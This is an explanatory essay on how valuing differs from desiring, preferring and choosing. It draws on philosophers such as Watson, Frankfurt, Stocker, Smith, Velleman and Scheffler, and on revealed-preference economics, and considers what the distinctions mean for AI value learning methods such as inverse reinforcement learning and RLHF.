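# Valuing, desiring and preferring: how they differ, and what follows for AI systems that learn human values

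## What do valuing, desiring, preferring and choosing mean?

Valuing something means holding it to be worthwhile, or caring about it as worthwhile. Philosophers disagree about exactly what valuing consists in and how it relates to wanting, preferring and choosing. The four usually go together. Someone who values music will tend to want to play or hear it, prefer it to some other ways of spending an evening, and choose it fairly often. But people also seem to want things they do not value, and to value things they feel no desire for. The difference matters in moral philosophy. It also matters in economics, where researchers infer what people prefer from what they buy, and in artificial intelligence, where engineers train systems on people's choices and ratings in the hope that the systems will act in line with human values.

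A woman might spend 80 of her 100 free evenings watching short videos and the other 20 practising the cello, yet say the cello matters more to her. She might also rate how the evenings feel, giving the cello evenings 8 out of 10 and the video evenings 5. What she values depends on which of these facts we count and what we mean by "value".

### Valuing, judging, wanting, preferring

Valuing is an attitude someone has, and value is what that attitude is about, the worth of the thing. "The cello matters to her" describes the woman, while "playing the cello is worthwhile" describes the activity and could be true even if she had never touched a cello. Everyday talk blurs this distinction. Tappolet and Rossi (2015), in *What is value?*, point out that "values" can mean things people deem good, such as knowledge or justice, or the ideals that guide someone's conduct, such as reliability and integrity.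 Philosophers also disagree about whether anything is valuable independently of what people think and feel. Realists hold that some things are, while simple subjectivists hold that for a thing to be good is just for someone to approve of it. One can study the attitude without settling that disagreement.

The influential "fitting-attitudes" analysis, which Rabinowicz (2013) sets out in *Value*, connects value to valuing by holding that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to favour it. The thing has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for its effects. Value and valuing still differ on this analysis, since something could be worth favouring even if nobody favours it.

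A value judgement is a judgement that something is good, bad, admirable, shameful and so on. Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, have equated valuing a thing with believing it valuable. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sides with those who distinguish the two, and cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of a reader who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them. A person can judge any number of things worthwhile but can care about only some of them, because there is a limit to how many things she can care about. Gary Watson at first treated valuing and judging good as the same thing, but later called that a mistake.

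Desire, or wanting, is a state that inclines a person to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. Typically, she will make herself a cup or feel the urge to. She will find the thought of tea pleasant and its absence unpleasant, she will keep thinking about it, and having tea will seem like a good idea to her. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential.

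The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In its usual version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring it about. A simpler version leaves out belief and says that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman with a tendency to stutter would then count as wanting to stutter. People don't act on a disposition every time, so someone can crave a mango and still not go to the shop. Likewise, the cellist may want to practise on every one of her 80 video evenings but want something else more.

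Rival theories start from the other things that happen to Nora. On pleasure-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to be pleased when it seems that you have it and displeased when it seems that you don't. On good-based theories, it is to believe that the thing is good, or for the thing to appear good to you. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the nature of desire, Lauria and Deonna (2017) complain that philosophers have mostly assumed the motivational view and seldom argued for it. They also describe a common way of contrasting desire with belief, by "direction of fit". When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, whereas when a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change. Philosophers call states of the second sort *conative*, meaning that they belong to desire, striving or will rather than to belief or feeling.

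The *valence* of an experience is its pleasantness or unpleasantness, which a person can register without planning to do anything. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book on how people explain action, Carruthers argues that valence plays a role in nearly all decision making. He also argues that philosophers have confused felt desires with goals, which he considers quite different states. If he is right, the cellist could have the goal of practising tonight without feeling any urge to.

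Nora can want tea and want coffee. Once she ranks one above the other, she has a preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as a subjective, comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and sets one item against another. Preferences can be partial or total. The cellist might prefer the cello for what she will have to show for the evening, and videos because they take less effort. These preferences are partial because each concerns only one respect. She might also have a total preference, all things considered, which may or may not follow from the partial ones by some rule. Economists usually mean total preferences.

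A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. People have many preferences that they never get to act on. For example, someone who holds a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing but can't choose to win.

### From purchases to rankings

Economists now start from preferences, but they once explained preferences by utility. In the theory of demand that William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger developed from the 1870s, as Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, utility meant felt pleasure and pain, and it came in amounts. A person preferred whatever would give her more utility. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure these amounts, and that economists should use only the order in which people rank things. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen tried to remove amounts from the theory altogether.

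In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson argued in the journal *Economica* that the same objection applied to preference rankings. Economists had stopped claiming to know by introspection how utility behaves, so he saw no reason to grant them knowledge of how a consumer trades one good off against another in her mind. He proposed to start instead from what people can be observed to buy.

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. Suppose a loaf costs 1 and a cheese 2, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys six loaves and two cheeses. Two loaves and four cheeses would also have cost 10, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more bread. Samuelson added a consistency condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, under which she must not reveal the opposite preference on another day. Suppose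 cheese goes up to 3, and she now pays 14 for two loaves and four cheeses. Her old basket would have cost only 12, so she has broken the axiom. Suppose instead that bread rises to 2, cheese falls to 1, and she has 8 to spend. She can now buy two loaves and four cheeses without breaking the axiom, because her old basket would cost 14, which is more than she has.

*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces how later work connected this test to utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to chains, so that a shopper who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C must not reveal one for C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that a finite list of purchases, which is all a researcher ever has, fits some utility function if and only if it passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test. A function fits the purchases if it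 gives each basket the shopper bought a number at least as high as that of any other basket she could have afforded. The result leaves aside trivial functions, such as one that gives every basket the same number.

A *utility function*, then, is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers:

u(A) > u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B.

In the basic form of a utility function, only the order of the numbers matters. If A gets 2 and B gets 1, then 900 and 3 would do equally well. Not every set of preferences can be represented this way. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's, which is impossible. Preferences also have no utility function if the person cannot rank some pair of options at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the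 example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct.

Economists use gambles to measure *how much* someone prefers one thing to another, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Say she prefers a holiday in Rome to a holiday at home, and a holiday at home to no holiday. We assign 1 to Rome and 0 to no holiday. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday at home and a ticket with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of no holiday, then the holiday at home gets 0.7. As on the Celsius scale, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary.

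Neither kind of number measures pleasure, though the word "utility" can suggest otherwise. Samuelson and William Nordhaus, in a well-known textbook that Korkotsides quotes in *Debunking utility*, tell students that it is often convenient to think of utility as subjective pleasure or usefulness, but that they should resist thinking of it as a feeling anyone could observe or measure.

"Revealed preference" has come to cover several claims, some much stronger than others. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates a research programme, which builds utility functions from records of choices and uses them to predict new ones, from the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence. The strongest claim is about what preferences are, and holds that to ascribe a preference is just to describe a pattern in what someone chooses. Beck rejects this claim, partly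 because what a choice shows depends on what the chooser believes. A man who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado has not revealed a taste for wasabi. Many people attribute the strongest claim to Samuelson, who wrote in 1938 of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", which does sound like it. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that this reputation is misleading, and that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson was defending a theory in which utility only ranks options. Most economists never gave up the idea that preferences are in the mind. The useful sense of the term for this report is the modest one, in which a revealed preference is a ranking that someone infers from what a person chooses.

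A *stated preference* is a ranking a person reports when someone asks her. She may put it in a sentence, give scores, or click on the better of two chatbot answers. The cellist's remark that the cello matters more is a stated preference. Her 8 and 5 are reports too, but she was rating how the evenings felt, so they are mainly evidence of her feelings.

### Value learning and the 100 evenings

In AI, *value learning* means trying to have a system infer what people value from evidence such as behaviour, ratings or conversation. Engineers usually express a system's goal as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, much as a utility function does. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people, or a model of people, rate higher. *Beyond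 Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that both methods assume a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences. It also argues that most work on aligning AI with human values assumes preferences are an adequate stand-in for values, and it rejects that assumption.

An economist could treat the cellist's 100 evenings as a budget. She was free to split them any way she liked and chose 80 and 20, so on this view she revealed a preference for that mix over 20 and 80, or over 100 evenings of either.

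An AI researcher would more likely take the evenings one at a time and allow for some randomness. The commonest model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is the expected utility of the option and β is a number for how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always taking the best. The odds of videos against the cello are then

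exp(β(U_videos − U_cello)) = 80/20 = 4,

so β(U_videos − U_cello) = ln 4, or about 1.39. With β set at 1, an evening of videos is worth 1.39 units more to her than an evening with the cello. Both methods put videos ahead.

In her own statement, she reverses the order and says that the cello matters more, but she doesn't say how much more or what she would give up for it.

The ratings also favour the cello, by three points an evening. If such ratings can be added up, which is a large assumption, the videos supplied 400 points of good feeling over the 100 evenings and the cello 160, for a total of 560. A hundred cello evenings at 8 would have totalled 800, but nobody knows whether the hundredth would have felt as good as the twentieth. Her ratings could also diverge from her statement. If she had a bad month and rated her practice evenings at 3, she might still say that the cello matters more,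 and mean it.

She values the videos if we go by her choices, and the cello if we go by what she says. Her feelings also favour the cello, but only while the practice goes well. How we interpret this depends on two questions. The first is whether a person can recognise a value, or rank one above another, without wanting or choosing anything. If so, her remark about the cello might express something about her values that is missing from both her desires and the count of her evenings. If not, the remark must rest on some desire or choice of hers, and we would want to know why she so often chooses the videos anyway. The second question, raised by the 8 and the 5, is whether felt value, the good or bad in how an experience feels, is distinct from the satisfaction of a preference. On 80 evenings she presumably got what she preferred at the time, and those evenings felt like a 5.

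## Can people want what they do not value, and value what they do not want?

The cellist who spends most of her evenings on videos seems to want one thing and value another. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), a paper about freedom, gives the best-known account of how this can happen. On a familiar view, a person is free to the extent that she can do what she wants. Addiction is a problem for this view, because an addict who takes a drug intentionally is doing something he wants to do, yet many of us would say he isn't in control of himself.

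Watson wanted to keep the familiar view, and he noticed that "what he most wants" has two meanings. It can mean the object of the addict's strongest desire, if we measure strength by what he does, or it can mean whatever he ranks highest in worth. The addict gets what he most wants in the first sense but not in the second, because his own motivation prevents it.

### Watson's two systems

Watson defines a person's *valuational system* as the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, yields her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that moves her to act. The two overlap a good deal in most people, but Watson thought they would coincide completely only in God, as traditionally conceived.

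Watson took the idea from Plato and contrasted it with Hume's view. For Hume, reason works out what is true and which actions lead to which results, but it doesn't supply any ends. In Watson's decision-theory version of this view, each outcome starts with a number for how desirable it is, and reason only calculates which action has the best expected score. For Plato, reason also sets the numbers. Judging something worth doing then motivates a person by itself, and that motivation can conflict with hunger or anger, which arise whatever the person judges.

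This allows for two kinds of mismatch. In the first, a person wants something but places no value on it. For example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, or a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Watson holds that the mother's valuational system assigns no value at all to drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

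People can also have a lasting desire for something they do not value. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and contrasts him with a man who has chosen celibacy because he thinks it is the most fulfilling life for him. The second man sees some value in sex but more in abstinence, so he gives something up by abstaining. The first sees no value in sex and so, in his own view, loses nothing. The two men could feel the same urges and behave the same way for forty years, and we could not tell them apart from a record of their conduct.

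Watson accepts that the unpleasantness of frustration gives the estranged man a reason to be *rid* of his desire, but a cold shower would serve that purpose as well as satisfying it would. He is less sure what to say about pleasure. Even the estranged man might have to admit that sex would be pleasant, which seems to give it some value. Watson doubts whether someone so anxious would find it pleasant, and whether pleasure is good regardless of what one takes pleasure in. Still, he concedes that, passing impulses aside, people may rarely want something without valuing it at all.

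The second kind of mismatch is much more common. The person sees value in what she wants, but the strength of her desire is out of proportion to that value. The cellist is probably an example. She might enjoy the videos and think watching them for an evening is a decent way to rest, but still want them more strongly than their place in her ranking warrants.

If the cellist picks up her phone while judging that it would be better to practise, she shows *weakness of will*, or *akrasia*, which means acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. On Watson's account, this is possible because judgement and appetite are partly independent sources of motivation. He admits in a footnote that this doesn't distinguish weakness from compulsion. A kleptomaniac also acts on a desire against his judgement, but most people would hold the cellist more responsible for not practising than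 the kleptomaniac for his theft, so something besides the gap between valuing and wanting must explain the difference.

Watson argues that the distinction between valuing and desiring depends on where a desire comes from, and that the desire's content does not reveal its source. I can want to eat because I am hungry, because I want to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. The desires that reflect our values do not always sound nobler than the others. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may recoil from it and feel guilty, even though she now sees no justification for staying married. Watson treats her aversion as a product of her upbringing and not as one of her values, although she might express it in moral language. People also value some of their appetites. Many of us would be sorry to lose our hunger and live on tasteless capsules.

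Watson holds that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when cool and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She must be cool because a desire can temporarily distort her judgement, as when a third drink seems like an excellent idea only while she wants it. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects that the word "defensible" begs the question. Suppose a man most wants to spend his evenings howling at the moon. Unless Watson explains what makes a life defensible, and to whom, the man can say that his is. This objection seems right against the idea that Watson has found ends with special rational authority. It is weaker against his psychological claim, which requires only that people have some ends they would stand by and some urges they wouldn't.

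In 1975, Watson allowed that people can want what they do not value, but he thought they could not value something without any disposition to want it. To value something, he wrote, is in part to want it in the appropriate circumstances. If someone claimed to value music but never felt the slightest inclination towards it in such circumstances, that would be evidence that she didn't value it.

### Frankfurt's orders of desire

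Four years before Watson, Harry Frankfurt tried in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) to explain how someone can be at odds with his own desires. He used only layers of desires, rather than dividing the mind into reason and appetite. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, though he may have no desire to take it.

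The doctor wants to have the craving but not to act on it. Usually, when someone wants to have a desire, she also wants it to move her to act, and Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*. He illustrates it with two addicts who both give in every time. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. The other addict may have the same conflict between craving and aversion, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*. Only the first addict can say that he takes the drug against his will.

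This is an appealing description of the cellist, who wants to watch videos, wants to practise, and wants her desire to practise to win. But Watson asks why this second-order desire should count as her own position in the conflict, when it is just one more desire added to it. She might be a wanton one level up, with desires about her desires but no concern for which of those second-order desires wins.

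Frankfurt saw that his account risked a regress, in which each level of desire needs another above it. He answered that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, and that this commitment settles the question at every higher level at once. Watson found this arbitrary if it just means refusing to go any higher. He added that if the commitment settles the question, the higher levels are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. The cellist is deciding tonight whether practising is worth doing, and it would be a little odd for her to begin by asking which of her desires she would like to be moved by. If she judges that it is worth doing, she will also want to act on her desire to practise, but that second-order desire follows from her judgement.

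A footnote of Frankfurt's seems to support Watson. Frankfurt allows that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. So wanting to want something could be a whim, which doesn't sound much like valuing it.

James Lenman, in *The Primacy of the Passions* (2018), offers a better defence of Frankfurt. He points out that our ordinary desires are a mess and will stay that way. For example, he wants to order every dish on the menu, but also to stay slim and save money. Desires about desires are easier to bring into some order, and he thinks this gives them their authority. That is a decent reply to Watson's challenge, but it makes coherence the source of authority, and higher-order desires matter only because coherence is easier to achieve among them.

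### Seeing the good and not wanting it

Michael Stocker's paper *Desiring the Bad* (1979) describes the opposite case, in which people value something without wanting it. Through tiredness, illness, apathy, despair or a sense of futility, they feel less and less motivated to pursue what is good. They needn't believe that there is less good to be had. In some of these depressions, Stocker writes, a person sees all the good there is to be won but lacks the desire or strength to pursue it.

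Michael Smith quotes this passage and answers it in his part of a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He starts from the idea that people deliberate in order to act. If there were no link between judging an option desirable and desiring it, someone could finish deliberating and think, "Yes, it's desirable, but so what?" Adding a further desire to do whatever is desirable wouldn't solve the problem, because that desire would also have to connect with her deliberation. The connection would presumably be a judgement that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and she could think "so what?" about that too. At some point a judgement has to connect with desire directly, and Smith sees no reason why the first judgement shouldn't.

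Smith takes Stocker's cases to show that this link normally holds but can fail when depression interferes with it. He concludes that someone who judges an action desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. By "irrational" he means that a perfectly rational agent would not suffer this interference, so a person can be irrational without being to blame. Stocker had rejected the charge of irrationality because apathy and despair are not always signs of it. Smith replies that they only need to be signs of it when they come between a judgement and the motivation to act on it, and he notes that the same conditions also stop people from drawing ordinary inferences.

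Smith thus keeps a normative link between judgement and desire, but concedes Stocker's psychological point. If he is right, the depressed person falls short of a standard of rationality only because she really does make the judgement and lack the desire. It is also unclear how many judgements the link covers. Smith discusses a challenge from Philippa Foot, who compared morality with etiquette. A person can know that she should answer a third-person letter in the third person and not care at all. Smith replies that recognising a norm is different from embracing it, and accepts that recognition alone need not motivate anyone.

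*Normative Judgments, Motivation and Evolution* argues on evolutionary grounds for a tighter connection between normative judgements and motivation. If these judgements helped our ancestors plan and cooperate by shaping their motivations, they would have done so more reliably by causing motivation directly than indirectly. Even if this is correct, it only gives us reason to expect that judgements usually motivate, which Stocker can accept.

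A better reply to Stocker is that severe depression may not remove desire at all. In *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a philosopher recalls lying paralysed in bed while desperately wanting to get up and function. The writer is baffled by the premise in some of the philosophical literature that severely depressed people don't want anything. This is one person's experience and may not be typical, but an observer who saw only the failure to get out of bed could easily have mistaken it for a lack of desire.

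A depressed person's desires may survive even when she feels nothing. If a desire is a disposition to act or feel in certain ways, something can keep it from showing, just as padding can keep a fragile glass from breaking. Xiang Yu, in *Well-Being, Depression, and Desire*, suggests that depression masks desires in this way. *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011) argues that a credible counterexample to the link between moral judgement and motivation would have to come from actual clinical depression, since a philosopher can invent a listless person to fit any theory. It also argues that the clinical evidence doesn't provide such a counterexample.

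Stocker's example is therefore less clear-cut than it first appears. The part that is hardest to deny is the more modest claim that someone's desire for a thing can weaken a great deal while her view of how good it is stays the same. Most people who have been ill or exhausted will recognise this, and it is enough to show that the strength of a person's desire for something is a poor measure of how worthwhile she thinks it is.

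### The guise of the good

Many philosophers would reject Watson's description of the mother in the bathroom, because they think people always see some good in what they want or intentionally do. This thesis, called the *guise of the good*, goes back at least to Plato. Smith's claim goes in the opposite direction, from judging something good to desiring it. Stocker's depressed person is not a counterexample to the guise of the good thesis, since someone who wants nothing can't want something she sees no good in.

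The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that, in order to want something, a person must "see what he wants under the aspect of some good", as E. J. Bond quotes her in *On Desiring the Desirable*, though the good may be imaginary. Her evidence was that we don't understand a man who says he wants a saucer of mud but can't say what would be good about having one. Nor do we understand someone who collects all the green books in his house and spreads them out on the roof for no particular reason. Sergio Tenenbaum gives a more everyday example in *The Guise of the Good*, a handbook survey. If a woman is pumping water so that it will travel another mile south, we want to know why she wants it there, but we don't need to ask why if she is pumping it so that children will have clean water.

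Joseph Raz argues in *On the Guise of the Good* (2008) that people who act intentionally see some value in what they do. He reasons that they know what they are doing, and that their beliefs about the action lead them to do it and guide them until it is finished. This suggests that they approve of the action in light of those beliefs, and to approve of something is to think it has some value. Raz uses "value" very broadly. He imagines a miner who votes on principle against closing the pit, though he has no hope of keeping it open. The miner might deny that his vote does any good, but Raz counts acting on a sound principle as one way for an action to have value.

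Raz deliberately limits his argument to intentional actions and leaves desires aside. The mother doesn't drown her child and the squash player doesn't hit anyone, so neither is a counterexample to his version. They do threaten the broader version that Tenenbaum defends in his own work, which covers every desire. The usual reply, given in Tenenbaum's survey, is that a desire is more like an appearance than a belief. A stick half under water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. Similarly, hitting his opponent can *look* good to the squash player even though he believes there is nothing good about it.

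Weakness of will is perhaps critics' most common counterexample, but it only refutes a strong form of the thesis, in which people always do what they judge best. In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz describes the weak-willed person as acting for a reason that she believes other reasons defeat, while still thinking that it shows some merit in the action. The cellist fits this description because she knows that videos are relaxing.

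The American philosopher Warren Quinn invented a stranger case, which defenders of the thesis often cite. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across, but not because he wants to hear music or the news, or to break the silence. Quinn argued that this disposition cannot rationalise what the man does, meaning that it doesn't make sense of his behaviour. Even Lenman, who thinks that value ultimately comes from desire, calls a desire of this kind odd and arbitrary.

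The radio man is a problem for anyone who thinks that a desire is only a disposition to act and that desires, so understood, make sense of what people do. But his case doesn't show that we can understand him only if what he does seems good to him. We would find him much easier to understand if he enjoyed the click of the switch, or felt drawn to it the way people are drawn to popping bubble wrap. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether enjoyment and attraction count as ways of seeing something as good.

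### Satan, despair and the broken crockery

David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), complained that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who never does anything without thinking it desirable. He wanted a theory with room for people who are silly, disaffected or satanic. He also objected that a small child wants things long before she has the concept of something being worth wanting, so her wanting can't consist in a belief that the thing is desirable. Tenenbaum's preferred version avoids this problem because it makes the appearance of goodness part of the attitude of desiring and doesn't require a belief that contains the concept "good".

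Velleman's main argument compares desire with belief. Believing something and fantasising about it both involve treating it as true, but only believing is an attempt to get the truth right. That is why a belief, unlike a fantasy, can justify a conclusion. Desiring something involves treating it as something to be brought about. To amount to a value judgement, a desire would also have to be an attempt to get right whether the thing really *ought* to be brought about, and Velleman sees no sign of this. He thinks desiring something does require tracking whether it is attainable. People can't desire what they take to be impossible, though they can wish for it.

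Velleman argues that desire does not aim at the good in the way that belief aims at the truth. Nobody can believe the proposition "I am five inches taller than I really am", because it is false on its face. If desire worked the same way, nobody could desire something under the description "bad" or "worthless". Following Stocker, Velleman holds that people do have such desires in silly, self-destructive and despairing moods. He describes a man so bitter that he smashes crockery because it is an utterly worthless thing to do. The man isn't doing it to feel better. If it seemed good to him for someone in his condition, he would avoid it.

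The same issue arises with Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe suggested that Satan might think good is slavish and see something fine in the freedom of an unsubmissive will. Velleman objects that this would be "a rather sappy Satan", who pursues evil for the sake of liberty and so still loves the good.

Comparing desire with appearance weakens Velleman's argument, because things can appear to be what we know they aren't. The squash player can know that hitting his opponent would be bad and still have it look good to him. But the comparison helps less with the crockery, because the act attracts the man *because* it is worthless. Defenders of the thesis have to say either that its worthlessness looks good to him, which Velleman's description rules out, or that he misunderstands his own state of mind. Raz accepts that people can be wrong about what they believe. He discusses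 Johnny, an adult who beats the water in his bath because he is pretending to be a fish, and who is puzzled by the idea that there is any value in this. Raz thinks the play-acting itself may be enough for us to attribute to Johnny a belief that there is some good in it, just as we can infer that someone who believes his brother is a bachelor also believes his brother is unmarried. He grants that this inference requires independent support for the thesis. If that support is weak, the inference makes the thesis very hard to test, because any apparent counterexample can be explained by attributing a hidden belief.

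Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, describes a more ordinary case, in which someone makes a cruel remark in order to hurt, knowing that it won't make anything better, and isn't too overcome by emotion to hold it back. Kirwin thinks a theory of action has to allow for such cases, but she also thinks there is something deeply true in the guise of the good.

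The thesis fits people who can say something in favor of what they do, including the celibate and the weak-willed cellist, and it explains why the radio man is so baffling. Its defenders have to redescribe the despairing man and, if they hold the broader version, the mother too. Watson and Velleman can take those two at face value, but they need to explain why wanting a saucer of mud for no reason seems so much stranger than wanting to smash a plate in despair. Velleman has the beginnings of an explanation, since he thinks an action can make sense in light of a mood without seeming good, and the man who wants the saucer of mud has no such mood.

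People can want what they do not value, even if Tenenbaum is right that hitting his opponent looks good to the squash player. The player still doesn't hold it to be worthwhile, just as someone who sees a stick look bent in water need not think it is bent. It is harder to say whether people can value what they do not want. Stocker's depressed person *judges* things to be good without wanting them, which amounts to valuing them if judging good and valuing are the same thing, as Watson holds in his 1975 paper. But if valuing also requires caring, then someone who can see that music is worthwhile but can no longer care about it may have stopped valuing it.

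## What is it to value something?

Philosophers have defined valuing as wanting, believing, caring or some mixture of the three, and whether people can value something they no longer care about depends on which definition is right. Most of the definitions work for ordinary enthusiasts but have difficulty with cases involving addicts, depressed people and a football fan.

### Wanting, and wanting to want

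On the simplest definition, to value something is to want it or take an interest in it. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry developed this idea in *General Theory of Value* (1926), arguing that a thing has value when somebody takes an interest in it, whatever the thing and whatever the interest. He counted liking, wanting and seeking as interests, along with their opposites. On his view, the silence of the desert has no value until a traveller finds it lonely and terrifying.

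Perry's view makes it easy to see why valuing moves people to act. It also covers infants and animals, which want things without reflecting on them. But it counts too many things as valuing. The mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child would value drowning the child for as long as the urge lasted. Perry could rank interests, for instance by intensity, and say that this one ranks very low, but Watson's point was that she doesn't value drowning the child at all.

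In his part of the 1989 symposium by Smith and colleagues, David Lewis started by asking what a value is. His rough answer was that values are the things we would value under ideal conditions. This is useful only if we can explain valuing without relying on the idea of a value.

Lewis rejected belief largely for that reason. If valuing a thing means believing that it is a value, then his definition becomes: something is a value if and only if, under ideal conditions, we would believe that it is one. The same is true of any property that we would get right under ideal conditions, so we learn almost nothing about value. Lewis also thought that if valuing were a belief, it would be a mystery why valuing is a *favourable* attitude. A person could have the belief and be indifferent to the thing, or even oppose it. (He had a separate, formal argument against identifying desires with beliefs.)

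A desire is at least a favourable attitude, but Lewis thought that valuing something isn't simply desiring it either. He described a thoughtful addict who wants his high but doesn't value it, even leaving aside the costs and risks, and who hates himself for wanting it. The addict doesn't want an ordinary sober state of mind, but he wants to want it. Lewis concluded that valuing something is desiring to desire it. On this view, valuing is still linked to motivation, but people can value things they don't yet want.

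Frankfurt's doctor is an awkward case for Lewis. The doctor wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't value the drug. Lewis could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, whereas valuing requires wanting the desire for its own sake. That reply handles the doctor, but not someone who values a thing without wanting to desire it. A child who adores her dog may never have had a desire about her own desires, and it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't value the dog.

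*Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) mentions two other proposals that start from desire. Gilbert Harman thought that valuing was a particular kind of desiring, but admitted he was "unable to say more about what kind". Michael Bratman thought that a person values something if she wants it and has a policy of treating that desire as giving her a justifying end when she deliberates. The unwilling addict and the doctor have no such policy. The child with the dog probably doesn't have one either, which is a problem for Bratman's account.

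### Believing and caring

Michael Smith defends the view that Lewis rejected, that valuing something is believing it valuable. He avoids the circle by explaining this belief in terms of normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in favour of acting in certain ways. To believe something valuable is to believe that we have a normative reason to act in certain ways towards it. This fits how people argue about values. They give each other reasons, change their minds, and think they used to be mistaken, which would be odd if values were cravings rather than beliefs.

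The hardest case for Smith is a reader who believes the Icelandic sagas are valuable but has no investment in them, because it seems wrong to say that she values them. Watson gave up his early view because, as Kubala quotes him, judging good "has no invariable connection with motivation".

The saga reader presumably lacks some sort of caring. Agnieszka Jaworska describes caring as a pattern of emotions. A woman who cares about her sister is glad when things go well for her, worried when she is ill and hopeful before her exams. These feelings form a pattern because they all depend on how her sister is doing. Caring of this kind takes little reflection, and Jaworska thinks young children are capable of it. In a 1999 paper she also argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they have lost the ability to plan their lives. If we identify valuing with caring,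 we can explain what the saga reader lacks without denying that the child values her dog.

But the addict is a problem for the caring account, because his hopes and fears may closely follow the supply of the drug. He is relieved when the dealer answers the phone and panics when the dealer doesn't. If caring is only a pattern of emotions, he seems to care about the drug, and so to value it. A defender of the account can reply that these emotions come from craving rather than real caring, but she then has to explain the difference.

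Samuel Scheffler's answer is to ask for more. He lists four things that valuing something involves:

1. a belief that it is good, valuable or worthy
2. a tendency to feel various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances
3. a disposition to experience these emotions as merited
4. a disposition to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action

On Scheffler's account, someone who values going to the opera believes that it is worth doing. The finale of *Götterdämmerung* makes her ecstatic, and she is disappointed if a performance is cancelled because of bad weather. She isn't embarrassed by these reactions, and she gives the opera some priority when she plans her month. Niko Kolodny took a similar approach to love, on which to love someone is to value one's relationship with her. This means believing that the relationship gives one reasons to act and feel in certain ways,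 and being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it.

The unwilling addict fails the first and third conditions, because he thinks the drug is worthless and his panic contemptible. The saga reader fails the second. Scheffler's account therefore classifies correctly both cases that the simpler accounts could not handle. With four conditions, however, a person can fail in more ways, and Kubala thinks people can fail the first and still value the thing.

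### Rafael and the football

Kubala imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport has no value. He believes that athletes earn far more than their social usefulness warrants and that spectators are mostly wasting their time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European Championship. He starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and talks about them with friends. He is frustrated when Spain score in the final and disappointed when Germany lose, and he isn't ashamed of any of this. He meets Scheffler's last three conditions without having decided that football is worthwhile. Kubala calls this case "Ignorance", because Rafael hasn't noticed that he values football.

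In the next stage, "Denial", someone points all this out to Rafael and asks whether following football is a worthy pursuit. He still says no. Perhaps he values the excitement of the tournament, which brings people together, rather than the football. Kubala suggests waiting to see what Rafael does afterwards. If he keeps watching and still cares who wins, he values the football.

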